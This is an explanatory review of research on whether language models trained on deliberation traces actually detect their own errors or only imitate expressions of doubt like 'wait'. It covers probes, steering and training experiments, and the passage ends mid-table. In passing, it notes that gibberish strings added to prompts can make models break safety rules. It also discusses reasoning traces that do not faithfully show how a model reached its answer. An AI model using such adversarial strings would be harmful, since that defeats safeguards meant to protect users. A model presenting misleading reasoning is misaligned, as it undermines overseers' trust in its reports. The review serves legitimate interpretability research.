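# Do models trained on human-like deliberation traces learn to monitor their own reasoning, and how can it be tested?

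## Deliberation traces and what it means to monitor one's own reasoning

A deliberation trace is written step-by-step reasoning that includes hesitation, checking, the discovery of errors and changes of course. Large language models now routinely write such traces before they answer, and developers also train models on them. A base model is trained only to predict text, while a reasoning model is trained further to write long reasoning before it answers. Researchers disagree about whether training on deliberation traces gives a model some ability to assess its own reasoning or only teaches it to write as if it were doing so.

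Suppose someone asks a model how many pencils there are in 17 boxes of 24, and it writes this:

> 17 × 20 is 340, and 17 × 4 is 78, so the total is 418. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 78. So the total is 340 + 68 = 408.

Two explanations would produce this same trace. The first is that by the time the model had written "418", its internal computation carried information that a step was wrong, and that information made "wait" more probable. The second is that "wait" was a likely next word because worked solutions in the training data often have it after a total. Rechecking an earlier product was then the likely continuation, and the model got 17 × 4 right the second time because it usually does. If the second explanation is correct, the model would have written "wait" about as often after a correct total.

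### Next-word prediction and hidden states

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give the usual training objective, a penalty that training tries to make small:

L(θ) = E [ − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ₊₁ | y≤ₜ) ]

Here y≤ₜ is the text so far, yₜ₊₁ is the token that follows, p_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to that token, and E is the average over the training texts. If the text continues with "wait", the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave "wait" a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01.

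The formula doesn't specify how the model should arrive at its probabilities, so it is compatible with both accounts of the pencil trace. If "wait" follows wrong steps more often than right ones in the training text, a computation that distinguishes wrong steps from right ones lowers the penalty, and the model may learn one. If simpler cues, such as the end of a calculation or a long stretch without a "wait", predict the word nearly as well, the model may learn to rely on those instead.

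Hidden states are the intermediate results a network computes between reading the text and producing probabilities for the next token. At each token position, every layer computes a vector, typically some thousands of numbers, which later layers take as input. The last vector determines the probabilities. If the model has registered a mistake by the time it writes "wait", researchers should find a trace of it in these vectors. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) examined these vectors in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and in its base version, using a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the hidden states of two models into a shared set of recurring features. A small number of features raised or lowered the probability of "wait", and interventions on many of them led to recognisably different behaviour: restarting from the beginning, recalling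 prior knowledge, expressing uncertainty, or double-checking. The word therefore has internal causes that researchers can find and manipulate. This result is consistent with both accounts, however, since a feature that promotes "wait" might respond to errors or merely to the end of a calculation.

### Where deliberation traces come from

Ordinary text contains few deliberation traces. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a writer who notices an error in an article deletes the line, so the finished article rarely shows a mistake followed immediately by its correction. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, similarly complain that language models "are rarely shown fruitful mistakes while training".

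Xiang and colleagues turn the complaint into a claim about how solutions get written. For a hard problem, they argue, the real process runs

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

where q is the question, the s terms are the published steps, a is the answer, and the z terms are the thoughts that came first and that nobody wrote down. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around points in a plane. The solution fits in a few sentences and needs no special knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. The solution is all over the internet; an account of why the obvious approaches fail is much harder to find. A model trained on the published version sees the steps and never the search.

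Models seem to have some sensitivity to errors before anyone trains them on deliberation traces. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models reasoning that contained misleading errors and found that they recovered more often as ordinary pre-training went on, even without a prompt to reconsider. Adding "Wait," helped further, but only when the model then reflected explicitly. In those cases, its accuracy matched that of a model told outright that the reasoning contained a mistake.

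Developers who want more than this can write or synthesise the traces. Gandhi and colleagues ran simple search programs on puzzles, wrote out each search as text, including dead ends, and trained a model from scratch on the result. Its search accuracy was 25% higher than that of models trained only on the optimal path. Ye and colleagues' "retry data" puts a wrong step next to its correction, in the form "A ⇒ B, oh I made a mistake, actually A ⇒ C". They generated the maths problems by program, so that every marked error was certain to be wrong and every correction right. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) follows a partial solution with a wrong step and then a special marker that means "go back". The rationale is that if the model learns to recognise the wrong step, it will have learned when to backtrack, that is, when to abandon or revise what it has just done.

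Reinforcement learning takes a different route and needs no example text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero in this way, directly from a base model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* puts the reward simply: 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise. (A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between set tags.) For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and attempt i received the weight

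Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The weight applies to the whole attempt, so a "wait" that led the model to correct its answer gets the same weight as a "wait" in the same attempt that did nothing. Training could come to favour well-placed doubt only over many problems.

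R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The word "wait" was nearly absent from its responses early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and took it as evidence that the model had developed reflection on its own. But at step 8,200 the company doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and responses became much longer, which could by itself make any word appear more often. *DeepSeek-R1* also says the base model's pre-training data included a good deal of reasoning, and some web pages with answers by OpenAI's models, so the model had already seen text of this kind.

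R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and for its successor, R1, DeepSeek went back to writing traces. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, another language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. R1 more often writes "I", while R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek gives a mainly commercial reason for the change, which is that users find such reasoning more engaging. It also warns that users may trust the reasoning more than they should, because its vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Developers rarely say so directly that a trace's human manner can come from editing.

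The third source is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's text. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning traces, and DeepSeek kept only traces that reached a correct answer. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these students did better than small models that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. The students also picked up the teacher's vocabulary for reflection. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that "wait" is the most common marker of reflection across the R1 models. But a student learns to write "wait" after the teacher's mistakes, and it may make its own mistakes in other places.

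Models seem to pick up the word "wait" mainly from reasoning traces in their training data. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted how often 120 models and intermediate versions of models wrote it. In the openly documented OLMo-3 7B, its frequency rose from 0.04 occurrences per thousand tokens after pre-training to 4.03 after mid-training, a stage whose data included reasoning traces. Of 14 models fine-tuned on traces from a base without the word, 13 took it up. Reinforcement learning alone almost never introduced it. In 17 of 18 runs from bases that lacked "wait", it stayed below 0.05 per thousand tokens, while accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 points across the runs. One 32-billion-parameter model improved its accuracy from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Where the base already used the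 word, some forms of reinforcement learning made it more frequent, raising it in OLMo-3 from about 5 to about 12.7 per thousand tokens.

These comparisons show the training stage at which models pick up the word "wait", but not which texts they pick it up from. Still, models can learn to reason well without using "wait", so it is hard to treat the word as a by-product of learning to reason well. Its frequent use is mostly evidence about the text a model was trained on, and whether it also carries information about errors is a separate question.

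### Monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary for monitoring one's own reasoning comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognitive processes into an object-level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of how the work is going. In monitoring, the meta-level receives information from the object-level; in control, it changes the object-level by starting, continuing or ending an activity. In the pencil example, multiplying is object-level work, registering that 78 is probably wrong would be monitoring, and going back to redo 17 × 4 would be control. Monitoring can occur without control. Nelson and Narens mention the limiting case of a spy, who has information about a system but no influence over it. A language model could similarly detect its own errors but be unable to correct them.

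One system can contain both levels. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes a small artificial network, shaped by simulated evolution, in which one part stores a pattern and another, built around a single neuron, detects whether the memory is there. These parts correspond roughly to the two levels. *SOMA* (2026) instead uses a fast second model to monitor a reasoning model as it writes and to intervene. In two reported results, this cut the tokens spent on overthinking by 36% and 16% without lowering average accuracy. SOMA was designed this way because reasoning models often run into problems without detecting them. The combined system has monitoring and control, but the reasoning model itself may have neither.

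Monitoring is also different from being right. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students were to study each item until they were sure of recalling it perfectly; on the test they recalled 49%. The students were monitoring their learning, and doing it badly. In the opposite case, a model might answer 95% of questions correctly while nothing in it distinguishes the other 5%. (Psychologists have measures of confidence that keep these two abilities apart.)

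A model can correct itself without monitoring its own reasoning. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe that AI researchers often use "metacognition" for plain revision in response to feedback, which only loosely fits the psychological meaning. When a user says the answer is wrong, or a program fails its test, the information about the error comes from outside the model. Even then, the model may not correct the error. When Ye and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that the first line of its solution contained a mistake, it could still reply that the solution was correct.

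Whether a system monitors its own reasoning is a separate question from whether it is conscious. *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) reviews evidence that infants of 12 to 18 months monitor their errors well before they can talk about their own minds, and that monkeys, dolphins and rodents monitor their perception and memory. Some theorists hold that real metacognition requires a judgment about one's own uncertainty. Others think feelings of uncertainty are enough, and consider those feelings conscious. Researchers can test whether a system carries information about its errors, and whether that information changes its behavior, without resolving this disagreement.

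The animal research had a dispute similar to the one about "wait". Early experiments let animals decline hard trials, and they did. Then computer simulations showed that simple learning from rewards, or a habit of avoiding difficult stimuli, would produce the same pattern. Proust recounts that researchers responded with designs that measured accuracy on a main task separately from the behaviour by which the animal regulated its answers. Nelson and Narens had similarly advised treating people's reports about their own thinking as data to explain, without assuming that the reports accurately describe the process, and "wait" should be treated the same way.

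### Probes, AUROC and steering

One advantage of studying language models rather than monkeys or students is that researchers can read and change every number in the models' hidden states. The figures in the following examples are invented.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, and training on many labelled steps has produced the rule "twice the first number minus the second". After the wrong total in the pencil trace, the state is (0.9, 0.3, −0.4) and the score is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. After a correct step, the state is (0.1, 0.8, −0.4) and the score is −0.6. The logistic function converts these scores into error probabilities of 0.82 and 0.35. If the probe also works on steps it has never seen, the hidden states contain an error signal, which is information that predicts whether a step is wrong.

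AUROC measures how well such a score separates two kinds of case. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. If three wrong steps score 0.82, 0.70 and 0.30, and three right ones score 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10, the wrong step scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is 0.30 against 0.35, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure is useful because errors are often rare. If 95% of steps are right, a probe that labels every step "right" is 95% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

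A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researcher can use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden state while the model runs and observing what changes. Adding (−0.8, 0.5, 0) to the state after the wrong total gives (0.1, 0.8, −0.4), exactly the state that followed the correct step, while the text still reads 418. If the probability of "wait" now falls from 0.40 to 0.05, and other vectors of the same size leave it near 0.40, then "wait" depends on the signal the probe reads. If it stays at 0.40, the error signal was present but "wait" has another cause. A fall alone is not enough, because the vector might act directly on the word "wait" with no connection to errors, so the same direction must also predict mistakes.

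### The question in testable form

When a model trained on deliberation traces shows doubt, does that doubt depend on an internal assessment of its own reasoning, and did the training create that dependence? Doubt here includes anything in the output that expresses it or acts on it, such as a "wait", a check or a change of approach. Some researchers would require more before calling this monitoring, for instance that the model have information about itself that a reader could not get from the text.

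Testing whether a model monitors its own reasoning requires experiments on that model that combine a probe with steering. To find out whether it learned this from deliberation traces, researchers need to compare it with the same model before it was trained on them. This comparison is easy to skip, but without it, a clear error signal in a reasoning model looks like a product of training on traces when the base model may already have had it.

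## Four answers to the question and the case for each

Four answers recur in the research. The imitation answer is that a model trained on deliberation traces learns to reproduce expressions of doubt, and need not check its own reasoning to do so. The learned-monitoring answer is that training on traces builds an error detector, because a model can't predict corrections well without detecting errors. The reuse answer is that the base model already has some internal signal of error or uncertainty, and training connects that signal to behaviour. The fourth answer, conceptual doubt, is that even a working error detector may be ordinary processing and therefore not metacognition.

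### Imitation

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for imitation. Their argument starts with the reward in reinforcement learning, which depends only on the final answer, so training does not ensure that the steps are sound or that the model writes "wait" where something went wrong.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model that writes "hmm" or "wait a minute" may be imitating "cultural routines" in the human writing it was trained on. If so, some passages of a trace will read as sensible reasoning because the training data contained similar passages, not because the model carried out the computation they describe.

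They apply this to the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported. A person may say "aha" because something in their mind has just changed. They argue that a language model has no such internal state, because when it computes the next token, the only difference from the step before is that its context contains one more token.

This argument is right about memory, but it doesn't settle whether the model noticed a mistake. A standard language model carries forward only the text and the hidden states it computed from that text, so it has nowhere else to store a realisation. Before it wrote "aha", though, it computed a vector that made the word likely, and the dispute is over whether that vector depended on a discovered mistake. *State over Tokens* (2025) keeps the part of the argument about memory. It holds that the written tokens store the state of a long computation, and that they affect the answer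 without faithfully explaining how the model reached it. The beads of an abacus similarly hold the state of a sum but don't show the rules for moving them.

If traces aren't thinking, something else must explain why models answer better after writing them. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text A such that

P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

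and training finds a way to produce such text. A doesn't have to make sense to a reader. They point out that strings of gibberish, added to a prompt, can get a model to break its safety rules.

In the pencil example, "wait" would help because it makes the model likely to calculate 17 × 4 again. But suppose a model gets such products right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If it writes "wait" at random, recalculates and keeps the new result, it is still right 90% of the time, because it replaces right results with wrong ones as often as the reverse. To become more accurate, the model needs second tries that are more reliable than its first ones, or a way to choose between the two results. Both are compatible with the imitation answer, since a model can compare two numbers on the page without any access to its own state, but anyone defending that answer has to specify which one explains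 the improvement.

Experiments with damaged training data give imitation some support. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) found that small models did about as well when trained on traces swapped between problems, and *Style over Substance* (Lippmann and Yang, 2025) found gains from distillation even with traces altered to reach wrong answers. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has evidence both for and against imitation. Removing reasoning keywords or training on incorrect samples did little harm, but the structure of the trace was critical. If the order of trying, doubting and revising matters more than the vocabulary, then the model learns more than a way of talking, though perhaps still a pattern it reproduces without checking its reasoning.

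The maze experiments bear on doubt only indirectly. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models on logs of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. These logs record which squares the algorithm explored but never mark a step as a mistake. The experiments show that traces can help a model even when they aren't true. They can't show whether a model writes "wait" after it makes errors, because the logs contained nothing like "wait" for the models to learn.

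The imitation answer may also hold for only some training methods. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the length of 14 models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.34 for six models distilled from R1, compared with 0.53 for six similar models that were not distilled from it. Hu and colleagues conclude that the distilled models copied how much R1 writes but not which problems it writes more on. They attribute this to a lack of "internal error signals", and credit R1's better result to reinforcement learning.

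But they measured the length of text and didn't look for error signals. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company, reached 0.56, and much of R1's agreement with people may therefore have nothing to do with long reasoning. Their "Linear Inflation Law", which says that distilled models multiply the length of their output by about 2.44 on every problem, can't explain the drop either. Hu and colleagues correlated the logarithms of length and time, and multiplying every length by the same number leaves that correlation unchanged, so a model that did this would have kept its 0.53. The distilled models must have lengthened some traces far more than others, in a pattern unrelated to what people find hard.

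Kambhampati and colleagues make a weaker claim than the full imitation answer requires. They argue that traces need not have a meaning people can read, and they exempt research into how the tokens help the model. They worry mainly about misplaced trust. In a study by members of the same group, people who saw a trace accepted wrong answers more readily than people who saw only the answer. All of this could be true even if a model has an accurate error signal.

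### Learned monitoring

The opposing case starts from what it takes to predict text. Xiang and colleagues hold that a model predicts well only by approximating the process that produced the text, which requires some implicit reasoning in its hidden states. One of their examples is the value of

(x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x

at x = π. The value is 1, because the first term simplifies to (x + 1)/x. To predict the "1" reliably, a model has to do the simplification somewhere, on the page or internally. When Xiang and colleagues wrote, in early 2025, GPT-4o and Claude never got it right if they had to answer at once. Prompts to think step by step made models much better at such questions.

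The process behind a deliberation trace includes evaluation. Anyone who solves a hard problem by search has to drop unpromising attempts and return to earlier points that look more promising. Both decisions depend on an estimate of the probability that a partial solution Sₜ will lead to a correct answer to question q, which Xiang and colleagues write as v(q, Sₜ). In the written record of such a search, attempts are dropped where v fell. A model that learns to predict these points should therefore learn something like v.

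Such an estimate would be useful to the model. Xiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that solved about 40% of a set of competition problems in a single try. Given 64 tries per problem, it produced at least one right answer for close to 85% of them. The model could often find the solution and had no means of recognising it. (The 85% assumes a perfect outside judge, so a checker inside the model would gain less.)

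The argument is clearest for the retry data that Ye and colleagues built. In their puzzles, the typical mistake is to calculate a quantity before the quantities it depends on. A correction follows every such mistake and never follows a correct step. To predict when a correction comes, a model must work out whether the quantities needed for the last step had already been calculated, which is the same as detecting the error. They report that models pre-trained on this data learned both to detect their mistakes and to correct them.

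Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. In the training text, corrections follow wrong steps more often than right ones.
2. Training rewards a model for predicting where the corrections come.
3. To predict this, the model must tell wrong steps from right ones.
4. A model writes by drawing on its own predictions, so whatever tells wrong steps from right ones will also govern when it corrects itself.

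### Does predicting "wait" require detecting errors?

The weak point is the claim that prediction requires telling wrong steps from right ones. Perfect prediction would require it, but a model may predict nearly as well from simpler cues, such as a hard problem, a long calculation or a certain style of writing.

An invented example makes the difference measurable. Suppose one step in ten in the training traces is wrong, and "wait" follows 80% of the wrong steps and 5% of the right ones. Suppose also a fifth of the steps are visibly hard, perhaps because the numbers are large, and 40% of the hard steps and 2.5% of the easy ones are wrong. The table compares three models, each making the best possible use of one kind of information. The penalty comes from the training objective, counted only for the choice between "wait" and anything else.

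| What the model uses | Average penalty per step | "Wait" after wrong steps | "Wait" after right steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate of "wait" | 0.377 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Whether the step is hard | 0.330 | 29% | 11% |
| Whether the step is wrong | 0.229 | 80% | 5% |

Knowing only how difficult a step is brings about a third of the possible improvement. Only a model that detects errors can get the rest, about 0.10 per step, so the training does push towards a detector, as the learned-monitoring answer requires. But the push may be weak. If a step has 20 tokens with an average penalty of 0.5 each, 0.10 is 1% of the total, and the model may be able to reduce the penalty further and more easily elsewhere. Detecting arithmetic slips requires redoing the arithmetic, which is harder than spotting large numbers.

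The model in the middle row has no error detector, yet it writes "wait" almost three times as often after wrong steps as after right ones. A researcher who compared only those two rates would wrongly conclude that it notices its mistakes. Among hard steps alone, it writes "wait" 35% of the time whether the step is right or wrong. A model with a detector would still write it after 80% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones. Tests of well-placed doubt therefore have to compare right and wrong steps of the same difficulty, length and style.

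The argument's strength also depends on the training text. It is strongest for retry data, where difficulty is a poor substitute for checking. Even there, better results don't prove that the model has a general error detector. Ye and colleagues got nearly the same benefit from "fake" mistakes, which they made by inserting a random later step too early, even though some of these insertions only changed the order harmlessly. A model could benefit from this data by learning only not to skip ahead.

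The argument is weaker for distillation, where the student's use of the word also reflects the teacher's habits. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found the same contrast in vocabulary as Kou and colleagues, and tentatively interprets words like "wait" and "maybe" as a sign that distilled models explore more alternatives. But the student could equally have picked up these words as a style, along with the answers.

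Reinforcement learning has an advantage over distillation here because the model trains on its own attempts and the failed ones count against it, so a habit of catching its own errors would tend to be reinforced. Hu and colleagues instead argue that distillation gives filler and crucial turns equal weight, while reinforcement learning sorts out which parts of a trace helped. But DeepSeek's method also gives every token in an attempt the same weight, and Kambhampati and colleagues consider such training close to imitation of the model's own filtered successes.

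### Reuse

The reuse answer is that much of the error detector may exist before training on traces starts. This differs from the assumption in the learned-monitoring argument that such training has to build the detector. Tracking errors can help a base model predict ordinary text, since what follows a mistake often differs from what follows a correct statement. For example, a reader objects, a teacher marks it wrong, or the final result doesn't fit. Training on traces, which is short compared with pre-training, would then only need to link a new behaviour to this existing signal.

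Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, hold this view. They found a direction in a base model's hidden states that, when added, makes the distilled version of the model backtrack but not the base model. They conclude that the training put an existing representation to a new use. They present the result as an existence proof. They studied one reasoning model, think the direction is one of several heuristics behind backtracking, and don't know what it represents.

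Ye and colleagues' work on error detection supports this answer. After pre-training on error-free solutions, a model needed only a very small amount of fine-tuning to detect its own mistakes with more than 99% accuracy. They infer that the model "already knows" it has erred, since such a small change could hardly have created the ability. Learning to correct the mistakes took much larger changes. In Nelson and Narens's terms, pre-training would supply most or all of the monitoring, and training on corrections would supply the control.

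Reusing an old signal doesn't by itself show that a model monitors its reasoning. That depends on what the signal responds to, which Ward and colleagues leave open. The signal might represent the likelihood of an error, the difficulty of the topic, or the point in a text where writers usually turn to something else. In the last case, the model would place "wait" where it looks natural, as the imitation answer predicts.

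### Conceptual doubt

A model that backtracks because it detects its errors might still not be using metacognition. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give reasons for this. They discuss models' reports about their own hidden states, but their argument also applies to backtracking.

Their first premise is that a language model uses hidden states for everything it does. When a model classifies a film review as positive or negative, it computes the answer from its hidden states, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. Introspection in the strong sense therefore requires second-order computation, which works on a representation of another computation in the same system, and not just an output that depends on an internal state. In Singh and colleagues' programming analogy, an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while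 a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

We can't tell from accurate behaviour which kind of system we have. Suppose tampering with a model makes one of its hidden-state vectors longer. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length passes a threshold would be reliable, but it would represent nothing about the model's processing. Similarly, a strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes, but saying that the strip represents the temperature adds little.

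The pencil example illustrates this doubt. A model that reads "17 × 4 is 78", computes 68 and registers a mismatch has found an error in arithmetic, as it would in a stranger's homework. Its conclusion is about numbers, not its own thinking. Singh and colleagues' example of a truly second-order state is "my answer was produced by guessing". A proofreader can't reliably tell whether the writer guessed by reading a confident, well-formed line. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection should give more reliable information about internal states than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation.

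Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another, but they describe evidence that would support it. A signal for "my processing is abnormal" should respond to various kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the system should use it as information about the processing, for instance to hedge or change course. The signal should also be separable from its usual trigger, so a supposed detector of tampering should not activate when the vector is long for some other reason. An error signal that made a model stop and recheck would already meet part of this standard.

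How much the doubt matters depends on which notion of metacognition one needs. Singh and colleagues address only the strong notion. They acknowledge a rival view that people know their own minds by making the same inferences they make about others, a standard models could meet more easily. Liu and colleagues collect definitions from AI research that range from judging one's competence from internal representations to maintaining performance by changing strategy when the task changes. Proofreading is enough for someone who only wants a model to catch its arithmetic slips, but it fails when the written line looks fine and the model had no good basis for it.

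### Which answers can be true together

Learned monitoring and reuse can both be partly right, since a base model might have a coarse uncertainty signal that training on corrections sharpens and connects to backtracking. Imitation can be partly right too. One model might write some of its "waits" in response to an error signal and others from habit, and only measurement can establish the proportions. Conceptual doubt is compatible with either learned monitoring or reuse, because it is a doubt about what to call the detector, not about whether the detector exists. The claim that no "wait" depends on an error signal does exclude the other answers, as does the claim that base models have no such signal before they train on traces.

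It is still an open question what different kinds of training produce. If training on corrections builds an error detector, it should matter whether the corrections in the data follow real errors. Misplaced corrections should work nearly as well if the model is only learning to imitate them. Learned monitoring and reuse both require hidden states to register errors, including errors that aren't obvious from the text, but only under reuse would the base model's states already do so. Even then, the model would be using this signal only if changing it changed how often the model backtracks.

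Behaviour can also distinguish between the answers. A model with an error detector should hesitate more after wrong steps than after correct steps of equal difficulty. It should also keep some of this ability in new domains, while a model that relies on cues such as large numbers should lose it where those cues no longer correlate with errors.

The last question, which matters most to conceptual doubt, is whose states the model reads. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own. An accurate signal of this kind may therefore reflect only how hard the question is for models in general, rather than anything specific to one model's own reasoning.

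## What different kinds of training on errors and corrections produce

Several groups have altered training data to test whether the corrections in it need to follow real errors. Most measured the resulting models' accuracy and few looked at where the models backtrack, so the results are better evidence of what makes a trace useful than of whether a model monitors itself.

### Detecting errors and correcting them

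Ye and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments in August 2024, training small models from scratch on generated word problems alone. All the numbers in the problems lie between 0 and 22, which keeps the arithmetic easy, so the models fail mainly by trying to calculate a quantity before they have the values it depends on. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23. A model pre-trained on error-free solutions solved 78% of the 23-operation problems.

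Every step begins by naming a quantity, as in "Define Central High's Film Studio as". If the model hasn't yet calculated what that quantity depends on, the step is already wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a small detector to read from the model's hidden states, at this point, whether the quantity was ready to be calculated. The detector was 99% accurate on average over all the quantities in a problem, but when the model had just made a mistake of its own, it recognised the mistake only about 60% of the time. These mistakes barely affect the average because they are a tiny share of all the cases. They are also unusually hard to detect, since something in the model's computation has already gone wrong. Error-free pre-training does leave a usable error signal, but a much weaker one than one would expect from the 99% average.

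They then used such a detector to interrupt the model. Whenever it flagged a step, a program deleted that sentence and the model wrote a new one, up to ten times per solution. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector raised it to 88%, or 90% when the model was allowed up to 50 new attempts. A model pre-trained on retry data, with false starts inserted at about half of the steps, reached 94%.

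So the model trained on corrections did better than a model with perfect error detection and 50 chances to use it. It must have learned something beyond noticing errors, such as finding a good step after a bad one or taking fewer bad steps.

The model also wrote corrections less often than they appear in its training data. In one version of the data, each step had a 20% chance of a false start, followed by a marker that means "go back". Copying that frequency would have produced the marker several times in every long solution. On the hardest problems, the trained model wrote it 0.2 times per correct solution and 1.5 times per wrong one. Ye and colleagues explain that a correct step is still the most likely continuation at every point, so a model that picks likely continuations rarely makes a false start. After a false start, what follows should be either the marker or an ordinary continuation,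 and in this data the right one depends only on whether the quantity is ready to be computed. This is good evidence that the model learned to detect one kind of error, though only within one kind of puzzle.

The "fake" mistakes directly test whether corrections need to follow real errors, because some of the steps marked as wrong were possible at that point. The table gives average accuracy over all the test sets. The model trained on data without corrections scored 91.8%.

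| Chance of a false start at each step | Real mistakes | Fake mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% |

Whether the corrections in the training data are justified makes almost no difference when they are rare, but when they are common, unjustified ones do serious damage, probably because the model learns to retract correct steps. If the model had learned only the form of a correction, it would not matter at high rates whether the corrections were justified. But the benefit at low rates can't be evidence that the model detects its errors accurately, since unjustified corrections help about as much.

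Ye and colleagues also tried adding the skill after pre-training. They fine-tuned the model pre-trained on error-free solutions on plenty of retry data, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. Accuracy on the hardest problems ended between 59% and 78%, depending on the settings, and never rose above its starting point. Training all the weights raised it to 89%, but took as much data as the original pre-training.

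This counts against the simplest version of the reuse answer, since the model had to change a lot before its existing error signal led to useful behaviour. Ye and colleagues conjecture that a model has to revise its internal computations after a mistake to find an alternative, and that it gets no practice at this from error-free data. Large models may differ, because their pre-training data is far more varied and already contains some corrections.

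### Training a model to go back

*Step Back to Leap Forward* makes going back an explicit action. The training penalty covers the correct beginning of a solution and the marker for going back, but not the wrong step between them, so the model isn't rewarded for predicting mistakes. On Countdown, a number puzzle, accuracy was over 40% higher than after training on optimal solutions alone. Ye and colleagues also tried leaving wrong steps out of the penalty and found it generally unnecessary.

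Part of this gain comes from an outer program that runs the search, rather than from the model's judgment. When the trained model solves a puzzle, the program samples several continuations. It moves some of those that contain the marker, the model's signal to go back, back one step and has the model expand them again. At the end, it selects the candidate to which the model gives the highest probability.

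Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, also examined whether models backtrack to the right place. Going back one step can leave a solver in the same dead end, and going back too far discards good work. In their main test, a model must find its way through a network while seeing only the exits from its current position. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 300 examples. It solved 3.8% of new networks after training only on successful routes, and 76.5% after training that included its own failed branches, each with the correct point of return. The share of its backtracks that went to exactly the right junction rose from 23.2% to 47.7%.

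This is a large effect, but mostly on control. In the network task, the model learns of a mistake when the next observation shows a failure or no exits, and training teaches it to choose where to return. Mistakes are harder to detect in planning problems with stacks of blocks, because a plan can obey every rule for many moves while undoing useful work. The same method raised the share of solved block problems from 29% to 50%, but only 14% of the backtracks were exact. The untrained model backtracked an average of 114 times per block problem and solved none of them. Beresnev and colleagues also found in Sudoku that more training on failures improved the backtracks but usually lowered the share of puzzles their main models solved. Training that directly targets backtracking can therefore improve it without improving reasoning.

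### Traces with the content damaged

Research on large models uses natural-language traces, which researchers can't label as precisely as generated puzzles. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. LoRA worked about as well as training all the weights, which was not true of Ye and colleagues' small models. This suggests the large model already had most of the necessary skills and learned from the traces when to use them.

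To find out which features of the traces mattered, they damaged 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in different ways. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
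| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
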